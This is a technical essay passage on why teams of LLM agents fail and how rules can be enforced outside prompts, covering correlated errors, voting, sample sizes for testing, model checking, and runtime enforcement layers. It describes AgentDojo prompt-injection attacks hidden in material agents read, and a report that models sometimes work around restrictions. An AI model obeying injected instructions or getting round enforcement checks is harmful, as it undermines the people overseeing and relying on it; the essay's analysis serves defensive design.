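With five agents, 20 steps and e = 0.001, this limit is 1.05 points out of a possible 20. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the limit. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the same kind of result for a single agent that imitates an expert, and credits it to Ross and Bagnell. The loss is at most eH², up to a constant factor, and never more than H.

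### After the first departure

These limits assume the worst about what happens after the first departure, because the rate e applies only to histories in which everyone has complied. After a departure, the agents face untested histories, where their departure rates could be much higher.

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that an imitator cannot avoid this problem in general. For any learning method, the loss on some task grows with the square of the task's length. At a state that never came up in training, the imitator has no data on what the expert would do or where each action leads. A tester who has seen only compliant episodes has a similar gap in their knowledge.

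There is some evidence that mistakes lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words and had them keep a running total as new words arrived. They then inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no more resistant. However, models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, so this may be less of a problem for current agents.

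In a team, a mistake can also spread to other agents. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the instructions of the agent that starts the work. In five of the six frameworks it tested, every agent eventually adopted the error, even where some agents' job was to review the others' work.

The effect on the final answer may be smaller. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave false information to teams of Qwen models answering questions from several documents. Accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average when one agent received it, and by 16 to 27 points when all the agents that read the shared input did. Other agents can therefore often make up for one agent's bad input, but much less so when they have all read the same false statement.

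### Why copies of one model are weak redundancy

A natural way to reduce errors is to ask three agents and take the majority answer. Suppose each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

If all three fail on the same inputs, the majority is wrong 5% of the time and the extra agents add nothing.

A simple model covers the cases in between. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) adds a shared-failure state, which occurs with probability q and affects all the voters. Suppose that all of them are wrong in this state and that each is otherwise wrong independently with probability p. The majority of three is then wrong with probability

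q + (1 − q)(3p² − 2p³)

The table keeps each voter's total error rate at 5% and changes how much of it comes from shared failures.

| Share of each voter's errors that is common to all | Three voters | A very large number of voters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.7% | 0% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| All | 5.0% | 5.0% |

More voters can remove the independent errors but not the shared ones. Anchan and Sen find the same floor in their model.

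Copies of one model make separate random draws, but at any given history they all have the same departure rate, so their errors may not be independent. An average rate of 5% could mean a 5% chance of error at every history, or certain error at one history in 20. Majority voting helps a lot in the first case and not at all in the second. It raises the error rate wherever each copy is wrong more than half the time, but not always. For example, if each copy is wrong 60% of the time at some history, a majority of three is wrong about 65% of the time.

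### How often do different models make the same mistakes?

Using different models helps, but their errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

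In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong option can be more tempting than the others, but shared errors weaken a majority vote whatever their cause. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting could not identify which one.

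Long before LLMs, Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently by different people often failed on the same inputs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using programs that 12 models wrote for 224 problems. After they discarded programs that failed basic tests, a single remaining program was fully correct 88% of the time on average, compared with 90% for a vote of three programs and 91% for a vote of five.

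They also calculated how much voting would have helped if failures had been independent. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of that gain overall, but only 27% when all three came from the same model, and 24% with five programs from one model. Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a second opinion would be most useful.

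Models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters.

Even when models' errors do not overlap, a vote may be no better than the best model alone. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read official hazard statements from images of web pages. On substances with several statements, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 7 in 69 and a small Qwen model made 30 in 70. The vote corrected 36 of these 37 errors, but using GPT-5-mini alone would have avoided all of them.

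The only error left after the vote came from the voting software. When one call to Gemini failed, the software required the other two models to agree, so an omission by either was enough to lose a statement. If the software that combines the answers fails with probability v, the system fails at least that often, however many voters it has. Tunctürk and colleagues estimate that a voter failing 5% of the time would remove most of the advantage over the second-best model.

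### Why do teams of LLM agents fail?

The best-known classification of such failures is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), by Cemri and colleagues. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it covers 1,642 recorded runs from seven software frameworks and has 14 types of failure in three groups. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes the groups as system design issues, such as agents disobeying their role or tasks having no stopping condition; misalignment between agents, such as ignoring what a teammate has reported; and verification failures, which are missing or incorrect checks of the results.

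*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares as 42% for design, 37% for misalignment and 21% for verification. The figures come from an early version of MAST that covered only about 200 runs, so they are a rough guide at best.

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 failed debates among agents using open-weight models. In 94.9% of them, the agents failed to correct an earlier mistake, and in 83.4% they had a problem reaching agreement properly, such as settling on an answer too early. The 94.9% figure is less informative than it looks, because a debate that starts with a mistake and ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to correct it.

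Their comparison of failed and successful debates is more useful. An LLM labelled the errors in 500 successful debates without being given the outcome, and found at least one in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. But the group held on to a wrong view of the problem in 60% of failed debates and only 8% of successful ones. Individual mistakes therefore predict team failure poorly.

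Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and larger teams more often suppressed a correct minority answer. Teams built from a single model had more trouble correcting mistakes than teams that mixed models, which fits the evidence on shared errors. Letting agents search for evidence helped most, cutting failures on questions that required several documents from 74.6% to 36.4%.

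These categories depend on how the team is built. Cemri and colleagues studied systems whose agents share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that have different owners and hold private information, and finds failures with no counterpart in MAST. For example, an agent may never discover that another agent has the ability it needs.

### How many clean tests are enough?

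Because agents may interact in ways that are hard to predict, it makes sense to test the whole team. Suppose a company runs N independent episodes and sees no violations. If the true violation rate is v, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − v)ᴺ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below v, the company needs enough episodes to make this probability 5% or less:

N ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − v) ≈ 3/v

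This gives 2,995 episodes for a failure rate of 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. The 95% refers to the test, which would catch a system with a failure rate of 0.1% at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular system is below the limit.

The company can allow for some violations if it plans a longer test.

| Violations allowed | Episodes to show a rate below 0.1% | Episodes to show a rate below 0.01% |
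| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

It has to choose the row in advance. If it extends a test after every violation until the numbers look good enough, an unsafe system has more chances to pass. If it edits the prompt after a violation, it has a new policy and has to start again from zero.

Systems that meet the limit can fail these tests too. A team with a true violation rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would have at least one violation in 78% of 3,000-episode tests.

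Testing whole episodes takes no more decisions than testing single decisions and multiplying the departure rate. To show that each agent's departure rate is below 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 clean decisions. An episode with five agents and 20 steps has 100 decisions, so this limits the chance of a departure to 10%. A test of 29 clean episodes, or 2,900 decisions, supports the same limit. Testing whole episodes can also reveal collective failures, which tests of single decisions miss.

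The calculation assumes that the company notices every violation. If its checks catch only half of them, it needs twice as many episodes. An LLM judge may miss violations because its errors correlate with the agent's. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company as the judge, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake.

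### What a clean result covers

Running the same episode 100 times shows how consistent an agent is on that task, which is what pass^k measures. But the runs are not independent tests, and they provide little evidence about other tasks. Tunctürk and colleagues made about 270 calls to three models, but used only nine substances. GPT-5-mini made no errors in 90 runs. When the researchers treated every run as independent, they estimated its failure rate at between 0.05% and 3.6%. When they counted each substance once, the range became 0.4% to 33.5%.

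The mix of inputs matters as well. Reliability engineers call the mix that a system meets in use its operational profile. If a share w of episodes is of type k, and the failure rate for that type is θ, the overall rate is

v = Σₖ w(k) × θ(k)

Suppose payment agent A breaks its rule 4.5% of the time when agent B has already paid, and never otherwise. If B has already paid in 1% of the test episodes, the overall violation rate is 0.045%, and a test with 3,000 episodes has a 26% chance of containing no violations. If B has already paid in 20% of real episodes, the violation rate in use is 0.9%, nine times the 0.1% limit that such a test would seem to establish.

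A test result also applies only to the tested joint policy, including its model versions, scaffolds and partners. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the assessment whenever the model, the prompt or the pattern of use changes.

### Computing the probability exactly

Testing estimates a failure rate from a sample. Model checking instead works through every situation that can arise in a mathematical model of the environment. Gross and colleagues applied it to LLM agents with memoryless policies, which act only on the current state. Their program works as follows:

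1. It describes the starting state to the LLM and reads an action from the answer.
2. It looks up every state to which that action can lead, with the probability of each.
3. It repeats this for each new state until there are none left.

Once the policy has fixed an action for every reachable state, only the environment's randomness remains. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with known probabilities of moving from one to another. Write x(s) for the probability of ever reaching a bad state from s. It is 1 in a bad state and 0 in any state from which no bad state is reachable. Elsewhere,

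x(s) = Σ Pr(s′ | s, π(s)) × x(s′), over every next state s′

A program called Storm solves these equations, so its results have no sampling error. Suppose the agent's action in some state leads to a safe end with probability 0.6, to a bad state with probability 0.1, and back to the same state with probability 0.3. Then the probability x of ever reaching the bad state satisfies x = 0.1 + 0.3x, so x = 1/7, or about 14.3%.

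Gross and colleagues checked five small open LLMs in three simple environments. The agent has to cross slippery ice without falling through a hole in Frozen Lake, avoid running out of fuel in the taxi task, and avoid bankruptcy in the stock market task. The table compares the LLMs with conventional reinforcement-learning policies.

| Environment | Probability of the bad event, five LLMs | Reinforcement learning |
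| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen Lake | 0%, 96%, 96%, 97%, 98% | 18% |
| Taxi | 0%, 0%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 0% |
| Stock market | 0%, 0%, 0%, 15%, no result after five hours | 0% |

The models had at most a few billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence about current frontier models. The 0% in Frozen Lake is also less impressive than it looks, because that policy could reach only four squares and stayed safe by never getting to the goal, which is six moves from the start.

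### Why this does not yet work for ordinary agents

Frozen Lake has 17 states, and the largest chain in these experiments had 691. An agent that remembers its history needs a separate state for every history it might reach. If each step can produce any of ten observations, there are 10²⁰ possible histories after 20 steps. With several agents, the program also has to track their memories together. Real tool outputs and messages are free text, which allows far more than ten possibilities, and often nobody has a model of their probabilities.

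The method also needs a fixed seed because the software that ran the models did not provide token probabilities. A fixed seed does not guarantee identical outputs on a shared server, so a policy deployed there may differ from the one in the proof.

When a model does reveal its token probabilities, we can partly check its random outputs. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) follow only the most likely next tokens, for instance until they cover 90% of the probability, and group all the others into a single unexplored state. The unexplored part can grow quickly. If the program covers 90% at each of 20 tokens, it may have explored as little as 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of the total probability. Even if it finds no bad text in that 12%, a strict guarantee would have to count the other 88% as potentially bad.

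### Checking a frozen policy instead

Another approach is to use the LLM only to write the policy. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, gave two LLMs a formal description of an environment and a requirement, and asked each to write all the weights of a small neural network. The network then chooses the actions. Its weights stay fixed, it always chooses the same action in the same state, and Storm can check it without further calls to the LLM.

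Small networks of this kind can express simple rules exactly. They use a function called relu, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For a balance b and an invoice x in whole dollars, the payment rule becomes

relu(b − x − 9,999) − relu(b − x − 10,000)

This is 1 if at least $10,000 would remain and 0 otherwise. A network could use it to decide whether to approve.

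DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro wrote networks for Frozen Lake, a stock market and a taxi that has to complete two jobs. In all 18 runs, the first valid network achieved the best possible probability of success. In the full set of experiments, the LLMs miscounted the rows of a large weight table in 38 of 95 answers, but the software detected these errors and prompted the LLMs again.

Gross also tested a stricter safety requirement, under which the taxi must complete both jobs and never carry a passenger with less than four units of fuel. All six runs ended with a network that met it with probability 1. One run shows why average accuracy is a poor substitute for a proof. The LLM's original network chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states, but still met the requirement because the taxi never reached the states where its errors would have mattered. After Gross's system gave the LLM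 a list of wrong choices to correct, accuracy rose to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to zero. Storm detected the problem, and one more correction fixed it.

The guarantee still covers only the environment as modeled. The six taxi networks were perfect on the original task, but it ended after two jobs, so Storm had not checked what they would do next. When Gross added a third job, four networks completed it with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The largest of these environments had 16,496 states, and each had a single agent. The same approach could cover a small team if all its members' policies were frozen, but replacing one of them would require a new check.

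A frozen network also needs numbers as input, so it cannot read an invoice. If an LLM extracts the amount and reads $3,000 as $300, the network will apply the rule correctly to the wrong figure. The company could add reading errors to the environment model and use Storm to calculate their effect, but it would have to test the LLM on a sample of invoices to estimate the error rate.

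## Which rules can be enforced outside the prompt?

Software outside the LLM can guarantee that a forbidden action never takes effect, however often the LLM chooses it, if the software can check the rule's conditions. With a team of agents, the software often needs facts that no single agent has, such as the true state and what the other agents are about to do. A recent model of the reinsurance business illustrates the need for outside enforcement, because it requires perfect compliance from agents that follow rules in prompts.

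### A team that must never break a rule

Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy to cover their own losses, such as those from hurricanes. *Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments* (Dong, 2025) treats pricing these contracts, called treaties, as a team decision. Dong works for Reinsurance Analytics, a firm in the industry.

The Reinsurance Constrained Multi-Agent Simulation Process (R-CMASP) extends the Dec-POMDP with catastrophe and capital simulators, which determine how the state changes, and with typed messages, such as proposals, critiques and constraints. Each agent has a local policy in the usual sense. In the implementation, the agent's local history is an LLM's prompt history, including tool calls, and its policy corresponds to a decision rule in the prompt.

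Regulations and company rules, such as minimum capital, define a feasible set F of states and joint actions. Dong requires the team to stay inside it with certainty:

Pr[ (s(t), a(t)) ∈ F for all t ] = 1

Prompts alone can't meet this requirement, because ordinary sampling leaves even a forbidden action with some probability.

### Replacing infeasible actions

Dong's Lemma 1 closes this gap by constructing a compliant joint policy π′ from any joint policy π. Whenever π would take an infeasible joint action, π′ takes the closest feasible one, with a fixed rule for ties. Dong assumes that a feasible replacement always exists. He claims that the team then stays in the feasible set with probability one, and that every feasible action keeps the probability it had under π.

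The feasibility claim is correct, but the guarantee comes entirely from the replacement, not from the prompts. The lemma holds for any joint policy, including one whose prompts tell the agents to ignore the rules.

The claim about unchanged probabilities is false in general. Suppose both payment agents have read $14,000 and each independently approves its $3,000 invoice with probability 0.9. Paying both invoices is infeasible, so the tie rule replaces that outcome with "only A pays".

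| Joint action | Probability under π | After replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both pay | 0.81 | 0 |
| Only A pays | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Only B pays | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Neither pays | 0.01 | 0.01 |

"Only A pays" was already feasible, but its probability rises from 0.09 to 0.90. Probabilities must add up to 1, so reducing the probability of infeasible actions raises the probability of at least one feasible action. Feasible actions can all keep their probabilities only if π never took an infeasible action.

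A weaker claim does hold. Write c(s, a) for the corrected action, which is a itself if a is feasible in state s. Then

π′(a | h) = Σ π(b | h), over every b with c(s, b) = a

Correction leaves each feasible action unchanged, so the probability of a feasible action can rise but never fall. Dong's proof sketch redirects probability in this way. The mistake is therefore in the lemma's wording, and the feasibility result still holds.

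### Why the replacement is not a local policy

After the replacement, A pays with probability 0.90 and B with probability 0.09. If they still chose independently, both would pay with probability 0.081, but they never both pay. No pair of local policies can produce the right-hand column of the table, because two independent agents can avoid both paying at these histories only if one of them never pays. In that case, either "only A pays" or "only B pays" could not occur.

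Whatever enforces the rule therefore needs access to both proposed actions before either takes effect, and to the current state. Dong's lemma refers to a history that leads to a state, but under partial observability even the agents' combined histories may not identify that state. If the company's rent is paid by direct debit after both agents have read the balance, neither history includes the debit, and replacing actions based on those histories could let through a payment that breaks the limit.

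It is simpler to leave the agents' policies as they are and treat the replacement as part of the environment. Each agent's action becomes a proposal, and the transition function applies the corrected version:

T′(s′ | s, a) = T(s′ | s, c(s, a))

With a central component, the agents still choose independently, and feasibility holds whatever models or prompts they use. Some rules don't need a central component. For example, an agent's own scaffold can enforce a ban on payments above $5,000, because the ban depends only on that agent's action.

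The lemma also doesn't define a distance between actions, so whoever applies it has to choose what "closest" means. If the agents could pay part of an invoice, the closest feasible action to paying both invoices in full might be to pay one supplier $3,000 and the other $1,000, which neither agent proposed. Refusing a payment is usually safer than substituting a different one.

### Can governance agents force compliance?

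Dong's Proposition 2, on negotiation, states that every episode has at least one "operational equilibrium", an outcome in which all actions are feasible, no critique is unresolved, and no agent can raise the team's reward by changing its own policy without breaking a constraint. The proof assumes that governance and compliance agents eventually force every infeasible proposal to change, and that negotiation ends after a finite number of rounds.

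The assumption about forced revision contains most of the result. In Dong's implementation the governance agent is an LLM, so it can miss a breach, and the other agents receive its objection as text that they may misread or ignore. If 2% of proposals are infeasible and the governance agent misses 5% of those, then 0.1% of all proposals are infeasible and go undetected. The governance agent also runs on the same foundation model as the other agents, so it may miss the same mistakes they make. Dong accepts that governance agents "cannot guarantee elimination" of LLM failures. Eventual correction is also not enough, because a correction has to arrive before the action takes effect.

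Negotiation may also never end. A pricing agent could alternate forever between a large share of a treaty, which the capital agent rejects, and a small share at a high price, which another agent criticises. This can happen even when there are finitely many possible proposals. A limit on the number of rounds would prevent it, but the outcome then depends on what the system does at the limit. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which one LLM call checks another's actions. After three attempts in a turn, the system carries out the last proposal even if the checker has rejected it, which ends the dispute but sometimes results in a violation. The system could avoid this by declining the action or asking a person when it reaches the limit.

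The proof that no agent can improve the outcome alone also relies on the agents finding any such improvement before they stop. But LLM agents can stop because none of them thought of a better proposal, so the end of a discussion does not show that no better proposal existed.

### The reinsurance experiment

Dong compared four systems on 500 synthetic treaties and averaged the results over three random seeds. Software generated each treaty as both text and structured data, so the structured data could be used to check how well a system had read the text. One system is rule-based and applies fixed pricing formulas. The other three, which use the same foundation model, are a single LLM with tools, the full team of agents, and the team without its governance and human-oversight agents. Pricing variance measures how much the recommended price changes between repeated runs, relative to the rule-based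 system.

| System | Pricing variance | Capital efficiency | Clause errors | Cases sent to a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based | 1.00 | 0.74 | 19% | 42% |
| Single LLM | 0.82 | 0.79 | 14% | 31% |
| Full team | 0.63 | 0.83 | 10% | 18% |
| Team without governance | 0.72 | 0.81 | 16% | 27% |

The full team did best on every measure, and the systems ranked the same when Dong changed the capital thresholds by 10%. Governance agents seem to help with reading contracts, since the team without them misread more clauses than the single LLM did. The figures for human intervention are harder to interpret, because a system that overlooks problems also reports fewer of them, and the team without governance lacked the agent that decides when to call a person.

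Dong says that the experiments assess feasibility and mentions "occasional violations" by the team without governance, but reports no feasibility rate or violation count for any system. Violations would have been easy to count, because the synthetic environment defines exactly what is feasible. Even 1,500 episodes without a violation, or 500 for each seed, would have supported only an upper limit of about 0.2% on the violation rate. The experiment also did not test the replacement in Lemma 1, because the capital, portfolio and governance agents enforced the constraints as part of their own policies.

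The experiment is therefore evidence that a team with defined roles and a reviewer can do better work than a single LLM, but not that prompts can ensure a constraint holds with probability one.

### Ways to enforce a rule in software

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls relying on instructions "Pretty Please" enforcement. It recommends using prompts to guide an agent and hard mechanisms to enforce any policy that is precise enough for them.

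The bluntest way to enforce a rule is to withhold a tool or a permission. An agent without access to the bank can't make a payment. If the bank refused transfers above $1,000 from B's login, B's share of a split budget would become a hard limit. But many forbidden actions use a tool that the agent needs for its ordinary work. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du et al., 2026) presents a set of test cases in which every violation uses a permitted tool, so a program has to examine the details of the call and its circumstances to catch them.

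Developers can also constrain the format of the output. As the model writes, software assigns zero probability to every token that would break the format and rescales the rest. The agent then can't produce an unreadable action or pay an account that is missing from a fixed list. But it can still output "approve" when the rule forbids approval, unless the software updates the list of options from the current state. For rules that state probabilities, the scaffold can draw the random number and select the action itself.

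A check before execution is more flexible. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a reference monitor, a program that examines each action before releasing it to a tool. If the rules forbid an action, the monitor blocks it and returns an explanation to the agent. It also tracks where information came from, so it can block an email that contains a secret. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) argues for checking actions against the real state of the system. The guarantee then depends on the checking software rather than on the model being correct or well aligned.

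Somebody has to turn the written policy into rules that such a program can apply, and LLMs can help. In *ActGov* (2026), an LLM drafts the rules, a logic solver checks them for gaps and conflicts, and an administrator approves them before they take effect. *VeriGuard* (2025) verifies the policy code mathematically, but in its experiments an LLM supplies the code's inputs while the agent runs and could get them wrong.

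A second model can also act as the checker. This suits vague rules but reintroduces the risk of failure. The guard that Shang and colleagues trained reduced successful attacks by 40–44% compared with policy prompts alone, so more than half of those attacks still succeeded.

### Repairing the payment example

The payment agents went over the limit because each read the balance and acted on it later, when the other agent was also about to pay. Suppose the company takes away their direct access to the bank and gives them a tool that sends requests to a payment service. The service keeps a total r of the money it has promised but not yet paid. When it receives a request for x dollars, it does the following:

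1. It reads the balance b and the reserved total r.
2. If b − r − x is at least 10,000, it adds x to r and accepts the request.
3. Otherwise, it refuses the request and reserves nothing.

A database can run all of this as one indivisible operation, so no other request can run between the read and the reservation. If these steps were separate, the service could read $14,000 for A and again for B before reserving anything, and the agents' original mistake would recur in the software.

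Suppose both agents request $3,000 at the same moment, and A's request reaches the service first. The service calculates 14,000 − 0 − 3,000 = 11,000 and accepts. For B it calculates 14,000 − 3,000 − 3,000 = 8,000 and refuses. The team earns 1 point, the maximum. The order of arrival breaks the symmetry, so the agents don't need to exchange messages or share a convention.

We can prove that the balance b never falls below the $10,000 limit. Let r be the reserved total. At the start, b − r is $14,000. The service accepts a request only if b − r will still be at least $10,000 afterwards. When the bank makes a payment, b and r fall by the same amount, so b − r does not change. Therefore b − r is always at least $10,000, and so is b, because r is never negative.

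The proof doesn't depend on how the agents behave, so it holds even if they approve every invoice they see. If each approves with probability 0.9, the expected return without the service is 2 × 0.9 − 100 × 0.9² = −79.2 points. With the service, the team earns 1 point unless both agents fail to ask, so the expected return is 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 points.

The service must control every withdrawal, including direct debits and payments by employees, and release a reservation if the bank rejects the payment. If an agent repeats a request after a lost reply, the service should recognise the duplicate. Otherwise it may pay a supplier twice, which would waste money even though the balance stayed above the limit. The limit also holds if an agent misreads an invoice, but the supplier gets the wrong amount.

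### What enforcement achieved in tests

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of this kind of enforcement on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks. They work for Corners, which developed the system, and have not released its code.

NOMOS turns a written policy into a list of rules. An LLM matches each sentence of the policy to conditions from a fixed vocabulary, such as "the user has not confirmed". A person prepares this vocabulary once for each type of business. Ordinary software then checks the rules for defects. While the agent works, the system compares each tool call with facts taken from tool results and the user's messages, and ignores the agent's claims. Each decision takes a few microseconds, without calling a model.

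The search for defects was essential. The retail policy tells agents to identify the customer first, and the LLM turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was identified. Because the rule also blocked the two tools that identify customers, the agent could never have used any tool. When Yu and colleagues removed all the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

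The table shows results for an agent running Gemma 4 26B. Yu and colleagues counted violations with a separate, hand-written set of rules. "Changes" are tool calls that alter the company's database.

| Measure | Airline, without | Airline, with | Retail, without | Retail, with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed on one try | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
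| Completed with no violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |
| Changes made per run | 1.41 | 0.46 | 1.34 | 1.28 |

Enforcement sharply reduced violations in both businesses. The rates without enforcement depend on a strict reading of the policy, in which each change needs its own confirmation. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, those rates are 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for the shop, and enforcement still reduces them to 2.6% and 5.3%.

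Neither change in the share of tasks completed on one try is statistically significant, but the airline agent completed significantly more tasks two, three or four times in a row. Many of its violations, such as cancelling a booking that didn't qualify, also made it fail, so blocking them gave it another chance to complete the task. *Reason Less, Verify More* reports a similar gain on the airline tasks, where four hand-written checks raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%.

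The rules did not fully match the written policies. More than half of the remaining violations in the shop involved two parts of the policy that the system had no rule for. The system also refused some cabin upgrades for basic economy passengers, although the airline's policy allows them. A program applies a mistaken rule every time, whereas an LLM might occasionally get the case right.

The drawback was much greater in some of the tests against prompt injection. Yu and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the material an agent reads. AgentDojo doesn't include policies, so they wrote a one-page policy for each of its four settings.

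| Setting | Successful attacks, without | Successful attacks, with | Ordinary tasks completed, without | Ordinary tasks completed, with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office documents and email | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Workplace chat | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The main rule in these tests allows an agent to act only on people, accounts or links that the user has named. In workplace chat, many ordinary tasks involve a link or channel that the agent finds by reading messages, and the rule can't distinguish these from an attacker's. Invoice payments have the same problem, because the supplier's account number is often only on the invoice. In one banking task, the system refused to pay a genuine bill for this reason. A list of approved suppliers would help if attackers can't add to it.

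In banking, where the result was 0%, the agent still responded to the attacker's instructions in 8 of 288 attack runs by paying someone in the account's transaction history. The rule also allows payments to anyone in that history, and the benchmark did not count these runs as successful attacks because the money did not go to the attacker.

### What an enforcement layer cannot do

A program can enforce a rule only if it can evaluate the rule's condition. It can easily check "keep at least $10,000" but not "treat customers fairly". Some rules combine both kinds of condition, such as the airline policy's requirement that the agent list the details of a change and then get a "yes". Yu and colleagues' hand-written rules for counting violations check for the "yes" but not the list, because a program can't reliably judge whether a list is adequate.

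Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that models sometimes work around restrictions, so an enforcement layer has to block every way to reach a forbidden result.

A feasible action also has to exist. Suppose an account balance must be at least $10,000, and a direct debit takes it down to $9,000. Every action now violates the constraint, even waiting, and Lemma 1 no longer applies. A hurricane can likewise push an insurer's capital below a required minimum. If the constraint instead forbids the agents from making any payment that leaves less than $10,000, they can always comply by waiting. Designers should therefore restrict what the agents do, and include a safe action such as declining or asking a person.

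Even when each action is checked, a team can end up unable to meet an obligation without breaking a rule. For example, the company may also have to pay $2,000 in wages on Friday. Paying a $3,000 invoice on Thursday leaves $11,000, which is within the limit, but the company then can't pay the wages without breaking the limit. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes that runtime monitors generally provide guarantees for only one step or a few. The payment service could reserve the wages in advance, but only if it knows about them.

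Finally, blocking forbidden actions doesn't ensure that an agent completes its task. In the experiments by Sah and colleagues, the checker intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed less than 5% of tasks without a violation. After a block, they completed the task in 21% of cases at best and almost never at worst. The models were small and an LLM did the checking, so a current agent with reliable software checks would probably do better. The airline results above show that agents can recover from a refusal.

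Even software that blocked every prohibited action would not prevent most failures in some kinds of work. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested 16 agent configurations on customer-management tasks, 165 of which included prohibitions. The agents respected every prohibition in 91.2% of 2,640 runs, and most failures came from required steps the agents missed. Software can refuse to close a case until the agent has sent a receipt, but it can't make the agent send one. If the receipt must always go out, the company can have the payment service send it instead of leaving the decision to the LLM.
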